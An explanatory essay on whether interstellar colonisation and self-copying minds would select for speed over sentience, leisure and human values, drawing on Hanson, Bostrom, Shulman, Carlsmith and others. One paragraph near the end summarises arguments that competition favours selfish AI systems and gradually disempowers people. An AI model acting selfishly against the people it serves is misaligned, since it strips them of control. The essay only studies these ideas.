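# Would competition in space select against sentience and human values?

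## What could be lost, and how selection could act on space settlements

A civilisation that spreads from star to star over millions of years may come to consist mostly of whatever spreads fastest, whether or not anyone wanted that. Writers in economics, philosophy and the study of the far future disagree about how much of human bodies, conscious experience and what people now value would survive. The subject is speculative, since nobody has yet sent a craft to settle another star, but much of the disagreement depends on models and calculations that readers can check.

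Settlements that spend some of their resources on good lives could be outnumbered by those that spend everything on expansion. Suppose two settlements are founded in the same century around neighbouring stars. One puts a tenth of its resources into good lives, through music, schools and care for the old, while the other puts everything into launching more ships. In this example, each all-out settlement founds two more in every round of launches, and each generous one, with a tenth less to spend, founds 1.8 on average. After ten rounds, the newest settlements number 1,024 of the all-out kind and about 357 of the generous kind, so roughly a quarter of them still put resources into good lives. After thirty rounds, the figure is 4%. This calculation assumes that good living must come out of the launch budget and cannot wait until the launches are over, that empty systems never run short, that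 no settlement conquers another, and that daughter settlements keep their parents' priorities. Most of the debate is about whether those assumptions hold.

The modern argument began when Carl Feynman suggested that a selection effect might determine how colonists at the outer edge of settled space behave in the long run. The economist Robin Hanson (1998) built a model of interstellar colonisation on this idea in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) extended the worry from the speed of colonisation to the minds of the competitors, warning that competition might eliminate consciousness or joy from a rich and clever society. Carl Shulman replied on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium (2012), where he compared two rival civilisations much like the two settlements above and argued that the humane one would lose almost nothing. The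 philosopher Joe Carlsmith returned to the question in July 2025 with a talk in San Francisco, *Can goodness compete?*, in which the hardest rival to match is one that values growth for its own sake. The following May, Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) discussed war between galaxies. In June, *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) revisited how far self-copying machines could spread through an expanding universe. In August, Goldstein and Salib (2026) defended markets and democracy in *Liberalism Forever* as the way to govern the far future, including space colonies.

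### Three separate losses

Humanness, sentience and human values are easy to confuse because every person alive today has all three. Humanness means humanlike bodies, minds and ways of life. Sentience, or consciousness, is the capacity for experience, such as feeling pleasure or pain. Human values are what people care about and act for. Carlsmith's list of goods that competition might erode begins with consciousness and also includes pleasure, beauty, leisure, concern for the weak, the prevention of suffering and adequate reflection on what is good.

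Settlers could lose their humanness while keeping sentience and much of what humans value. For example, a settlement might consist of uploads, minds that run as software after a detailed scan of a human brain. They would have no bodies and could copy themselves at will, and after centuries of redesign their thinking might retain little of the human pattern. They could still feel joy and grief, make beautiful things and look after those among them who fail. Bostrom would not count this as a catastrophe, because in his view it makes no fundamental moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, so long as there is somebody whose welfare matters.

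Sentience could conceivably be lost while human values survive, at least as goals that steer conduct. Androids might live much as people did on Earth, in villages, with human faces and human talk, under laws against cruelty and standing orders to keep up the gardens. If nothing in their circuits gives rise to experience, nobody would enjoy the gardens. Such a place may be impossible. Carlsmith treats it as an open question whether consciousness comes with being an intelligent agent that models itself and the world. If it does, the androids would have experiences.

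Human values can disappear even if human bodies and feelings remain. Over forty generations, a colony of people who still feel hunger, tiredness and fear could come to value only the next launch. They would give up music as a waste of time and abandon anyone too weak to work.

How much is at stake therefore depends on which loss a writer means, and evidence about one does not carry over to the others. For instance, human crews are too heavy to win a race between the stars, which is a strong reason to expect humanness to decline at the edge of settlement. But this does not settle whether the machines that travel in their place feel anything, or whose purposes those machines serve.

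Carlsmith has a useful way to separate that last question from the others. Suppose a parent hires a security guard to protect the children while they sleep. The guard supplies the labour, the parent's care for the children is the value that directs it, and the children are what the parent values. These roles usually overlap, since most people work for their own welfare or their family's, but they don't have to. In space, a probe could do the travelling and building, and the founders' wishes could direct it, all for the benefit of the people who later lived at the destination.

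Carlsmith thinks that biological humans will lose as labourers once technology nears its limits, and he gives little weight to the hope that everyone will keep wanting human priests and poets. Conscious beings could still benefit from work they don't do themselves, because an unconscious machine could in principle gather resources for them. But Carlsmith's picture assumes that machines can serve human values without the work changing those values, and he suspects that the two can't be separated so fully. Agents that come to value power or resources for their own sake, rather than for what they can be used to achieve, may gain a competitive advantage.

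### What selection needs

Selection can act on space settlements only if their strategies differ, those strategies are inherited, and they affect how far the settlements spread or how long they survive. This can happen without anyone intending the result.

The rise of farming is the nearest historical case. According to Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, farming produced more food than foraging on the same land, so farming societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Foragers had to move away, die or take up farming. After thousands of years nearly everyone farmed, although early farmers were worse fed and sicker than the foragers they displaced. Assadi uses the term "evolutionary future" for this type of future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The definition is deliberately neutral about whether the result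 is bad.

Competition from farmers removed foraging as a way of life, but foragers' lineages could survive by copying their rivals and taking up farming. Space raises the same question on a larger scale, which is whether humane settlers could copy the fastest strategy and still keep what they care about.

Space settlements would meet the conditions for selection under assumptions that Hanson calls common, though he allows that others would be reasonable. He assumes that colonists' values are diverse or changeable enough, that colonies are free enough to act on them, and that waves of colonisation start far enough apart for the fastest strategies to take over the edge.

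The case for selection among space settlements is weakest on variation. Living things vary partly because their genes copy imperfectly. A computer can compare redundant copies of a file and repair the errors, and Shulman expects this to make meaningful mutation many orders of magnitude rarer than in life on Earth. If every settlement in a lineage inherited an identical, unalterable plan, there would be no variation within that lineage for selection to act on.

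That reply addresses copying errors, but variation has other sources. Rival founders may differ from the start, so *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis* considers selection between civilisations as well as within each one. Settlers who can learn and revise their aims may also drift apart even if every file they inherited stays intact. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) notes that low rates of migration could leave interstellar colonies culturally isolated, which would let such differences persist. Founders who want to prevent all variation must therefore control how every later mind interprets the inherited files, as well as preserve the files themselves.

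### Distance and control

A central government could in principle outlaw the fast strategy, but distance would make the law hard to enforce because no signal or ship can travel faster than light. News from a settlement 100 light-years away takes a century to reach the capital, and orders take another century to get back. Suppose that settlement illegally launches a probe outward at half the speed of light. When the news reaches the capital, the probe is 150 light-years away. If the probe keeps going, a police ship that leaves the same day at 60% of the speed of light catches it 1,500 years later, 900 light-years from the capital. The probe could also stop along the way and build a thousand more before the ship arrives.

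Hanson assumes that nobody enforces claims to unsettled systems, so each goes to whoever lands first. A related doubt arises in the search for extraterrestrial life. Some astronomers suggest that aliens haven't visited because their civilisations have agreed to leave Earth alone, as in a zoo. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* reports the objection that such an agreement would require a single dominant culture across the whole galaxy, which looks contrived given the galaxy's size and the finite speed of light.

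These points are stronger objections to control by command than to rules that travel with the settlers. Founders could write limits into every probe before the first launch, while all the parties still live around one star and can inspect each other's work. Hanson (2008) leaves room for this in a later essay, where the mix of behaviours among future colonists depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during one crucial era. Assadi adds that artificial intelligence able to do nearly all human work might enforce rules indefinitely if its own goals stayed fixed, since it need not age or die and its operators might reset it if it strayed. Goldstein and Salib describe a looser arrangement, a hierarchy of federations in which rules grow weaker as the territory they cover grows. How much variation this would leave for selection depends on what the rules covering the most territory forbid.

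### Self-copying probes and the reachable universe

The settlers in most of these arguments are machines. A self-copying probe, often called a von Neumann probe after the mathematician John von Neumann, is an uncrewed spacecraft that flies to a star system, mines material there, builds more probes and sends them on. Hanson calls these craft "seeds" and the places where they land "oases". Shulman says a probe would need propulsion, fuel, a manufacturing plant and an artificial intelligence with enough stored knowledge to run the operation. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) notes that small, light probes suit fast interstellar missions because they need less fuel and reach higher speeds, and compares them to species that produce many offspring quickly.

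Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) recounts Michael Hart's 1975 argument that probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light could spread throughout the galaxy in as little as 650,000 years, and in 2 million at most. Both times are short compared with the age of the universe, which is nearly 14 billion years. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* lists factors that critics say Hart's simple picture omits: limits on the range of a probe, deliberate population control, and cultures that lose interest in expanding. The same paper warns against treating a living species' gradual settlement of inviting worlds like the indifferent spread of machines. The warning applies here too, because a finding about one may not hold for the other.

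The accelerating expansion of space also limits travel beyond the nearest galaxies. The farther away a galaxy is, the faster it recedes, and past a certain distance a probe that left today would never arrive, even at almost the speed of light. The region within that distance is called the reachable universe, and Shulman roughly estimates that it extends a few billion light-years in each direction. Expansion does not hinder travel inside the Milky Way, which gravity holds together, but it acts as a drag on longer journeys, and slower probes can reach less of the universe.

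So the race has an end, and its outcome depends heavily on how many rounds of launches come before it. In the calculation at the start of this section, the generous settlements have 42% of the newest systems after three rounds and 4% after thirty. *Space races* contrasts Hanson's model, in which short hops and many generations give selection time to work, with long-range settlement, which involves few generations. *Relativistic Colonization* describes an extreme version of long-range settlement, due to Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, in which a single solar system has the material and energy to send a probe directly to every reachable galaxy. Each probe then copies itself from star to star within its galaxy. Under that plan, selection between galaxies would have almost nothing to act on after the first launch, though a contest inside each galaxy could still run for many rounds.

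### Where the views part

Five disagreements remain, and a writer can take either side on one without being bound on the rest.

Shulman thinks settlers can preserve their founders' wishes while losing too little speed to notice amid the accidents of interstellar travel. In Hanson's model, however, settlers who travel below the highest sustainable speed fall behind the frontier.

Defence also matters, because a slower lineage keeps what it has settled only if others cannot easily take it. Rob Wiblin, who presents the AI researcher Beren Millidge's analysis of war between galaxies, believes we can predict a good deal about such wars from known physics. Carlsmith is surprised at how confident people are that the defender would win.

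A third dispute is about how selection acts on populations while they spread. Either speed or luck may decide who leads the frontier, the moving outer edge of settled space. Those who fall behind may die out, or they may hold most of the territory for a very long time.

It is just as unclear whether sentience is a burden at all. Bostrom sees no strong reason to think that conscious minds will stay competitive once engineers can build other kinds of minds. If every sufficiently capable mind is sentient, competition cannot remove sentience, though it could still make those minds miserable.

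The last question is whether anyone should limit the competition. Bostrom argues that if evolution would by default eliminate what we value, the only remedy is a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, which need not be a government. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would require considerable limits, at least on rivals that want growth for its own sake, but is frightened of what enforcing them might involve. Goldstein and Salib would rely on markets and democratic government, adapted to new kinds of citizen. They are content to let whoever reaches a resource first keep it, because they expect later trade to move it to better uses.

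## The case that the frontier selects for speed

Hanson's argument that slower settlers lose the frontier depends on the balance between how many probes a colony can build and how many fail on the way to the next star.

### The model

A probe lands in an empty star system and builds a colony. The colony stays for a time s while its usable resources grow to an amount R, and then it spends them all on new probes. If each probe costs C, the colony can launch R/C of them. Dust grains, cosmic rays and internal faults destroy many in flight. Hanson writes A for the number of probes a colony must launch to expect one survivor after a journey of length x, and A goes up with distance. The average number of surviving daughters per colony is therefore

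G = R/(CA).

If a colony launches 100 probes and one in 50 survives the trip, it leaves two daughter colonies on average. Each generation takes a time T, which is the time spent settled before launch plus the flight time. A lineage that travels a distance x per generation therefore advances at an average speed of x/T.

A colony can raise that speed by launching its probes earlier or by sending them farther before they stop. Either choice reduces its number of surviving daughters, because an earlier launch gives it less time to build and a longer flight kills more probes. Suppose the colonies at the frontier each produce two surviving daughters. A few of them could launch somewhat sooner, average one and a half daughters, and still grow in number while pulling ahead of the rest. They would then be the frontier, and some of their descendants could do the same again. This can continue until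 G falls to 1, because a lineage with fewer than one daughter per colony dies out. Hanson's stable frontier is the combination of stay, distance and probe design that makes x/T as large as possible while G equals 1.

So at the frontier, an average of one probe from each colony succeeds, whether the colony launches ten or ten trillion. Ten years later, in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson compared this to a plant that scatters thousands of seeds and leaves, on average, one new plant.

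Heavy losses make hardy probes very valuable. If every light year carries the same risk, halving that risk cuts the number of launches needed for one survivor from A to the square root of A. In Hanson's example, a trillion plain probes are worth a million that are twice as hardy, or a thousand that are twice as hardy again. Each probe with half the risk is therefore worth a million plain ones. The advantage shrinks when losses are lighter. If one in 20 plain probes survives, a probe with half the risk is worth about four and a half plain ones.

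If the risk per light year is constant, even the leading colonies in a race for speed wait to launch their probes until their own growth rate has started to fall, because until then the benefit of building a little longer outweighs the delay. Hanson infers that settlers with frontier preferences would not leave the Solar System in earnest until economic growth here slowed, which would reverse the historical trend.

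### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how much speed a lineage might lose by using resources for something other than probes. Let a colony's resources, measured in probes, be R = (s/10)³, with s in years. That is enough for one probe after ten years, eight after twenty and 27 after thirty. Let A = exp(0.01x), with x in light years, so that roughly 1% of the remaining probes fail in each light year. Each probe takes C = 1 unit of resources and flies at 90% of the speed of light (0.9c).

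With G = 1, a colony that builds for s years can reach a distance of x = 300 ln(s/10) light years. Flight speed is fixed, so the lineage advances fastest when it covers the most distance for each year spent building, which happens at s = 10e, or 27.2 years. The colony then launches 20 probes on a flight of 300 light years, and one survives. Each generation takes 27 years of building and 333 years of flight, and the frontier moves at about 0.832c.

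Suppose another lineage spends half its resources on living well. This affects its launches in the same way as doubling C. The best hop is still 300 light years, but a colony needs 34.2 years to gather the resources for its 20 probes, and the lineage advances at about 0.816c. Its speed penalty, the fraction by which it spreads more slowly because of what it carries or spends resources on, is 1.9%. Over 10,000 light years, it arrives 236 years late on a journey of about 12,000 years.

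| Share of resources spent on living well | Stay in each system | Speed of advance | Distance behind when the leaders have gone 10,000 light years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.2 years | 0.832c | – |
| 10% | 28.2 years | 0.830c | 27 light years |
| 50% | 34.2 years | 0.816c | 192 light years |
| 90% | 58.6 years | 0.766c | about 800 light years |
| 99% | 126.2 years | 0.653c | about 2,150 light years |

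The penalty is small for two reasons. Resources grow as the cube of time, so a colony doubles them by staying only 26% longer, and the stay is a small part of each generation. But if colonies grew ten times more slowly, using half their resources to live well would slow the lineage by 10.5%. Flying probes at 0.8c instead of 0.9c would also slow the lineage, by 10.4%, even if it used no resources for comfort. Anders Sandberg has made calculations on how much faster probes could fly with extra resources.

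Even so, the 2% penalty understates the generous lineage's disadvantage. All-out settlers who also stay 34.2 years in each system can send 40 probes instead of 20, and two survive. They therefore double their numbers in every generation, while the generous settlers only replace themselves. If the two groups start with equal numbers and empty systems remain plentiful, all-out colonies outnumber generous ones by 1,024 to one after ten hops. By then the generous lineage is only 71 years behind the leaders. That delay matters less than the many rivals travelling beside the generous settlers, who will lose most of the good systems to them once those run short.

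### What the result depends on

The model requires varied values, independent colonies and unenforced claims to empty systems. It also requires many generations of colonies, because a lineage that gains seven years per hop needs many hops to get far ahead. Hanson also leaves out differences in how hard it is to defend a system against later arrivals. As evidence that selection can start early, he cites William Bainbridge's 1984 computer simulations, in which selection occurred even across fairly small regions of space.

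To simplify the mathematics, Hanson also assumes that technology has stopped improving and is the same for everyone. He treats star systems as alike and evenly scattered, with one kind of resource in each, and assumes that a probe that finds its target occupied is too weak to try another. He later allows for different kinds of star system, and most of his results still hold.

Hanson's 2008 essay adds two conditions that could easily fail. One is that no probe can cross a million light years quickly and reliably in a single voyage, which rules out Armstrong and Sandberg's plan to launch probes directly to every galaxy. The other is that neighbouring systems gain little by working together. Hanson admits that on Earth people far behind the frontier have competed well with people on it. He attributes this to economies of scale, but assumes they would not matter in space. If a dense cluster of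 old systems could build better probes than a lone outpost, or build them with fewer resources, its settlers, who would have the most developed societies, might overtake those on the frontier.

According to the same essay, rules could still prevent the race while the home system is growing or innovating quickly, because it can send later, richer and more advanced expeditions to overrun anyone who breaks them. Once growth slows, this becomes harder, and the expeditions cannot catch a fast frontier that already has the same technology. This fits awkwardly with the 1998 result about timing, because settlers who wait for growth to slow before they leave would set out just as the home system loses its power to punish them.

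Hanson estimates at least a 5% chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5% of our descendants in a million years. This is a modest claim for such a forecast, and he presents the analysis as a baseline to compare other scenarios against.

### From speed to what people care about

The "value" in the equations is a number attached to landing a probe at a given place and time, and nothing in them refers to experience. A settler who loves speed for its own sake gets the same number as one who hopes to plant gardens at the destination, provided both behave alike on the way. Concluding that a race for speed leads to the loss of humanness, sentience or human values therefore requires a further premise, that the trait in question makes settlers slower.

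This premise seems sound for humanlike bodies. Hanson expects probes to be between the size of a pollen grain and a battleship, and dismisses the giant starship with a human crew as parochial. Hardiness is also valuable, so a colony would rather use spare mass for shielding than for cabins. But travellers could arrive later as signals, or the probe could carry the information needed to build minds at the destination. A humanlike way of life would then mostly use the colony's resources, as in the worked example.

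Leisure and comfort also look vulnerable. Frontier settlers in the 2008 essay spend few resources on luxuries, because those resources could speed up their growth or travel. Colonies neglect the long-term state of the systems they use, and probes neglect the space they cross. Hanson finds it hard to say what kinds of minds these settlers will have, but he does not conclude that they lack sentience. He writes that they "can still find value, nobility, and happiness in their lives", and he puts them in roughly the position of most wild animals, or of most humans through history who lived at subsistence level.

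The effect on values is harder to infer from the model. Hanson concludes in 1998 that selection should make frontier settlers "primarily value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge", but his mathematics supports only the weaker claim that they will act as if they did. Shulman replies that humane settlers can compete in the same race and postpone living well until it is over. That depends on whether a lineage can act this way for millions of years without coming to care about staying at the leading edge.

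### What lies behind the frontier

Most of settled space will eventually be far from the frontier, so the settlers who fall behind matter more overall than the leaders do. In Hanson's model, many settlers fall behind through small accidents of timing and speed, and they then find more of the nearby systems occupied. Later generations stay longer in each system and build more probes. They also accept poorer systems and devote more resources to finding out which ones are still free. Because they build for longer, their numbers grow even as they fall farther behind.

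They also care less about regaining ground. A position slightly farther forward is worth more because the next landing will be less crowded and the generation after that inherits the advantage. Each landing uses up part of this advantage, so it shrinks from one generation to the next, but it does not vanish. In the 1998 model, the stragglers keep their ancestors' preferences and go on chasing the frontier. They refuse to settle where growth is too slow, and if a mass launch has used up the resources for quick growth, those who stayed behind want to leave as soon as they can.

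The wave would therefore use up some of a region's resources and leave much else untouched. Settlers race to use unowned resources because anything they leave will go to somebody else, which Hanson calls burning the cosmic commons. But they skip projects that take too long to yield a return, such as collecting most of a star's light. Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. In the message that announced the paper in March 1998, he predicted large, almost lifeless regions with many used-up systems and crashed probes.

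Hanson pointed out that the sky we see is compatible with this model. A survey of 230 nearby Sun-like stars had found that surrounding matter intercepts less than 1% of each star's light, so nobody there is collecting most of it. Our system might be one that the settlers passed by. But a universe in which almost no star system ever gives rise to interstellar settlers would look just as quiet, as he acknowledges. To tell the two apart, astronomers would need to find the advancing frontier itself at a great distance, a shortage of the resources that allow fast growth, or debris. So far the model has explained only why we see no sign of settlers, which many other hypotheses also explain.

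In the 2008 essay, Hanson now argues that the interior may be full of life. He reasons that a lineage can stay competitive at the frontier for a long time even if its colonies far behind sometimes divert a tiny fraction of their resources from chasing it. If a few colonists stayed in each occupied system, or even in a few rare ones, they could soon develop the whole region. They would be hard to remove, because Hanson assumes that conquering even a moderately developed system takes far more resources than it yields, although long-range weapons might destroy one with few resources.

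Selection acts only weakly against leaving such people behind, so Hanson expects their way of life to be somewhat arbitrary, an accident of how their ancestors happened to encode their habits. Humane societies could therefore exist across most of settled space, but this possibility is seriously limited because everyone who stays descends from people who had kept up with the frontier until then. A fondness for music or a concern for the weak would have to persist through all those generations while putting the people who had it at almost no disadvantage, and then show itself once their descendants fell behind.

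Some traits that people value could help a lineage compete. Hanson suggests that a very intense race might select for extreme cooperation among neighbouring colonies on the same path, which would divide targets among themselves and keep outsiders away. These colonies would act loyally towards one another, but outsiders would not benefit.

Hanson calls the neglect of slower waves perhaps the most serious gap in his analysis. A second wave, whose members might have very different preferences, could follow the first and use the systems that grow too slowly to interest the leaders. Hanson thinks one could reasonably ignore this wave if it moved at well under 79% of the first wave's speed, because it would then have covered less than half as much volume. That reasoning doesn't apply to a lineage that is only 2%, or even 20%, slower.

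### The claim that restraint is selected

Some astronomers have used natural selection to argue for the opposite result. In a 1984 passage that Hanson quotes, Michael Papagiannis wrote that the enormous distances between stars confine every civilisation to a finite system. Those that kept growing would meet a crisis, and only those that turned to "non-material goals" would survive it. The galaxy would then fill with stable, highly ethical and spiritual civilisations. *The Evolution of Technological Civilizations* (Papagiannis 1988) gives the underlying premise that moving resources between stars is unrealistic, so a civilisation that is to last one to ten million years must hold its use of matter and energy almost constant.

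That premise could be true without affecting Hanson's argument about the frontier. His probes send nothing home and live on what they find where they land. A colony that has launched new probes can collapse without ending the lineage, much as an annual plant dies after setting seed. Papagiannis asks which civilisations last longest in one place, while Hanson asks which leave descendants farthest out, so restraint may well be an advantage in Papagiannis's case and a disadvantage in Hanson's.

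Newman and Sagan (1978), in *Galactic Civilizations*, expected population growth to fall towards zero even after accounting for migration. They drew on Sebastian von Hoerner's calculation that if population keeps growing at 2% a year, within 500 years even settlers spreading at the speed of light would have filled every reachable habitable planet to Earth's present density. This is because population grows exponentially, while the volume of space within reach grows only as the cube of time. Newman and Sagan concluded that every society that wants to avoid severe overcrowding must practise strict population control.

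The arithmetic is right, but population control is only one way to satisfy it. On Hanson's frontier, the number of leading colonies also stays constant, because nearly all the probes die. A limit on growth means that something must stop the increase, but that could be wise restraint or a very high death rate.

Newman and Sagan modelled settlement as a kind of diffusion to estimate how fast a restrained civilisation would spread, assuming that emigrants leave only from the outermost worlds. In their typical case, the population grows by 0.01% a year and one person in 100 million emigrates each year. The front advances at about three millionths of the speed of light, slower than the Voyager spacecraft. The nearest such civilisation, some 200 light years away, would take over 30 million years to reach Earth and would settle more than 200,000 planetary systems on the way. With strictly zero population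 growth, it would take 13 billion years.

The difference between this slow speed and the 0.832c of the worked example comes mainly from what the settlers are allowed to choose. Newman and Sagan fix one growth rate and one emigration rate for everyone. In their equation, speed is proportional to the square root of the emigration rate, so a lineage that sent out a hundred times as many emigrants would advance ten times as fast. If even one group did this and taught its children to do the same, it would lead the front. The slow result therefore depends on no group doing this, and Newman and Sagan give two reasons why none might.

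The milder one begins with an advanced society that might abolish disease and ageing, leaving accidents as the main cause of death. Interstellar flight is more dangerous than staying at home, so if caution is inherited, selection would leave only people with a deep passion for a long life. The result could be a civilisation with "a profound commitment to stasis" and little wish to settle other stars. But Newman and Sagan assume that the cautious and the bold reproduce at the same rate. This omits the main advantage of leaving, since a settler who survives the trip has an entire star system for their descendants, while those at home must limit their numbers more strictly the longer they live.

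The same two astronomers give war as the other reason, in a 1983 article that Hanson also quotes. They argue that civilisations devoted to territory and violence do not last long once they have invented apocalyptic weapons. Those that survive have learned to live with others in mutual respect, and this must be true of every state and every individual, with almost no exceptions. So the only societies that last long enough to settle much of the galaxy are those least likely to attempt galactic imperialism.

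This argument may help explain who leaves first. While everybody lives around one star, a single war could end the whole civilisation, so only a peaceful one might ever reach other stars. The argument applies much less to the later race, because a people can be gentle with its neighbours and still hurry to claim every empty system. And once a lineage has spread across hundreds of light years, a war that destroys one system leaves the others standing, so the selection for peacefulness weakens just as Hanson's selection for speed begins.

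The requirement that every individual comply is also very demanding. Nielsen (2017), in *Stagnant Supercivilizations and Interstellar Travel*, observes that tolerance of risk varies from person to person. If fast interstellar flight became possible and only 1% of more than seven billion people were interested, there would still be 70 million explorers. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) similarly criticises many arguments from sustainability for a "monocultural fallacy", the assumption that everyone in a civilisation will behave alike.

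Brown (2000) made a version of this objection in a mailing list post, *RE: Kardeshev is pre-Spike thinking*. Brown imagined a population in which 99.999999999% choose not to copy themselves. The few replicators, which copy themselves and pass on their traits, would still eventually take over. If they doubled freely while the others held steady, they would equal the others in number after only 37 doublings. Hal Finney objected that this assumes the replicators keep their desire to replicate and that nothing constrains them. Brown answered that the environment need only allow natural selection. Brown thereby concedes much of Finney's point, because a civilisation that could detect and stop every replicator would have made selection impossible.

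Restraint therefore requires either enforcement or an inherited preference for it that never varies. Papagiannis relies on the exhaustion of a home system, and Sagan and Newman on the self-destruction of violent civilizations, but neither mechanism would stop a patient, peaceful lineage that wants more stars.

Enforced restraint might not be humane either. The writer David Brin, in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, suggests that most intelligent species may get stuck in feudal societies, whose ruling castes forbid spaceflight because they fear anything that might threaten their position. Members of such a civilisation could stay at home for a very long time and keep their bodies and feelings, but most would live in poverty and ignorance.

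## The case that competition removes sentience and leisure

Hanson's settlers lose what they value only if it slows them down on the way to the next star. Bostrom argues that consciousness and play could disappear even without interstellar travel, in any economy where minds can copy themselves and nobody restrains them. He sees no strong reason to assume this will happen or to rule it out. He argues against the belief that evolution, which led from unconscious life to minds that talk and reason, will continue to lead to good outcomes.

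Past progress is weaker evidence for that belief than it seems. Suppose life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it arose. Observers would exist only on the remaining planets, and all of them would see a long climb towards intelligence in their past. Even if that climb was close to inevitable, traits that gave an advantage in the past may stop doing so when conditions change.

### Two futures that need no frontier

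In Bostrom's first scenario, some people become uploads and make many copies of themselves. Engineers then learn to isolate single faculties, such as arithmetic or language, and connect them to parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard work together more easily and earn more, so the standard spreads. An upload rents an arithmetic module to do its accounts, later a language module to put its thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to scan its goals and manage its affairs. Uploads that insist on doing their own thinking are like people who grow their own vegetables. They may enjoy it, but they get less done, and their rivals gradually outcompete them.

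The result is an economy of components, some much simpler than a human mind and some far more complex. Bostrom compares the large ones to companies and states, which most of us assume have no experiences of their own, even though the people in them are conscious. The small ones are more like a piece of computer code, or the brain tissue a surgeon removes to treat epilepsy. An economy made up only of such components could be richer and more intelligent than any society today, yet contain nobody who could benefit from it.

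Several things must all be true for this to happen. Mental faculties must be separable enough to trade, and Bostrom admits that they might not be. An arithmetic module may have to fit a particular language module, and both may have to fit the executive, in which case the most efficient bundle could be about as complex as a human mind. Rented modules must also outperform those a mind develops itself, and copying must go unrestrained. Finally, the new arrangements must lack conscious experience. Bostrom gives this last premise the least support. He argues that there may be no niche for minds with a human architecture and then asks readers to imagine that whatever replaces them is not conscious, but a non-human architecture does not by itself rule out sentience.

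His second scenario doesn't need that premise. Everyone stays conscious, but the activities that make life worth living become rare or vanish. People enjoy jokes, dancing, friendship and food because a taste for such things helped their ancestors survive and reproduce. Bostrom sees no guarantee that it will keep helping. The fittest way of life might be endless drab work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

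Population growth drives this scenario. Average incomes have risen for two centuries because the economy has grown faster than the population. Population growth has been limited partly because many people want few children, and partly because a couple can have only about one child a year, who then takes about 15 years to mature. An upload could copy itself almost at once, and the copy would be an adult. The population might double in days, which no economy could match, and a welfare scheme that guaranteed every copy a minimum income would soon go bankrupt. Income per head would fall until it barely covered the cost of staying in operation. From then on, an upload that spent part of its income on concerts could afford fewer copies than one that didn't.

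Only a few people need to choose this life for it to spread. Bostrom assumes that some people alive today would happily give up leisure to have more copies, and Sebastian Hagen seemed to be one of them. When Bostrom announced the essay on a mailing list in 2004, Hagen replied that he might give himself such a mind as one of the first things he did after uploading. Michael Wilson (2004) quoted this in his own reply, *Re: The Future of Human Evolution*, and was appalled by how cheerful Hagen sounded. Uploads that mixed modules or enhanced themselves could also end up like this unintentionally.

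When generations are short, even a tiny reproductive handicap can nearly eliminate conscious agents within centuries. Suppose conscious and unconscious agents start in equal numbers, but the conscious ones multiply 0.1% less in each generation. After 10,000 generations, the unconscious agents outnumber them by about 22,000 to one. Software that copies itself every week would get there in about 190 years. In Hanson's worked example of a frontier, by contrast, each generation lasts 360 years and covers 300 light years, so settlers cross the Milky Way in about 330 generations. With the same handicap, conscious settlers would still make up 42% of those who reached the far side, because the whole crossing involves only as much selection as six and a half years of weekly copying. If consciousness slows multiplication even slightly, competition in the economy at home may therefore threaten it more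 than competition between interstellar settlers, and the first probes might leave with no sentient agents aboard.

Agents that keep consciousness and a taste for play, which Bostrom calls "eudaemonic", could lose the competition without going extinct. Their numbers might never fall, even as their share of wealth shrinks towards zero. Bostrom would still call this a disaster, because their rivals would use up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported better lives. Eudaemonic agents might also do better in an open war for resources than an ecologist would expect, because, unlike plants, they can join alliances. If mind-scanning let allies prove that their commitment was permanent, those who joined the winning side could be safe for good. Bostrom would rather achieve that security through a singleton, without the war.

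Two later works make related arguments about artificial intelligence on Earth. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that competition will push companies and armed forces to hand more and more work to AI systems, and that the systems that spread will tend to be selfish. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that governments and firms serve people partly because they need human labour and cooperation, and that this need weakens as machines replace people, even if the machines aren't selfish. Carlsmith thinks the clearest way to state this sort of concern is that competition can penalise good values even after engineers have learned to make AI pursue the goals they choose. Both works are mainly about who holds power, so they bear more on human values than on whether anyone will be conscious.

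### Usefulness and display

An obvious objection to Bostrom is that consciousness must be useful, or evolution would not have produced it. He answers this only indirectly. Human desires already differ from what would maximize reproduction. He gives the example of sperm banks, where a man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate as often as he could, but hardly any man does. Similarly, minds like ours may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which cannot copy a faculty at will or send large amounts of data directly to another brain. If engineers remove those limits, the best design may change.

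This refutes the claim that past advantages will always remain advantages, but it isn't evidence that consciousness will stop being one. The limits Bostrom lists concern copying and communication, and he doesn't connect either to experience. Someone who thinks experience is closely connected to flexible thought could accept everything he writes about neurons and still expect the faster minds of the future to be more conscious than we are.

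Bostrom gives more attention to the hope that play and art will survive as forms of display. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry, so peahens can trust it as a sign of good genes. Much of what people do for fun may also be a hard-to-fake signal of wit, wealth or strong allies. If advanced minds still needed to impress one another, they might write poetry, or even stay conscious, because doing so would be reliable evidence of their qualities.

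He doubts this for three reasons. First, many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and uploads would reproduce without sex. Second, advanced minds might be able to prove their qualities in ways that use fewer resources, much as a bank judges a loan applicant by accounts and ownership certificates more than by an expensive watch. Third, display can be worthless in itself, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed for status by publicly destroying large amounts of their own wealth.

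The point about sex is the weakest of these, because people also use display to win allies and frighten rivals, and nations put astronauts on the Moon partly for prestige. Inspection could replace much of this inside a single economy, where an auditor can examine a mind directly. It would work less well between distant settlements, which could falsify the data they sent, so display might still be useful in space. But settlers could show their strength by burning vast amounts of fuel instead of making music. Even if they chose music, a machine without conscious experience might compose it, so display could preserve much of culture even if no one were left to enjoy it.

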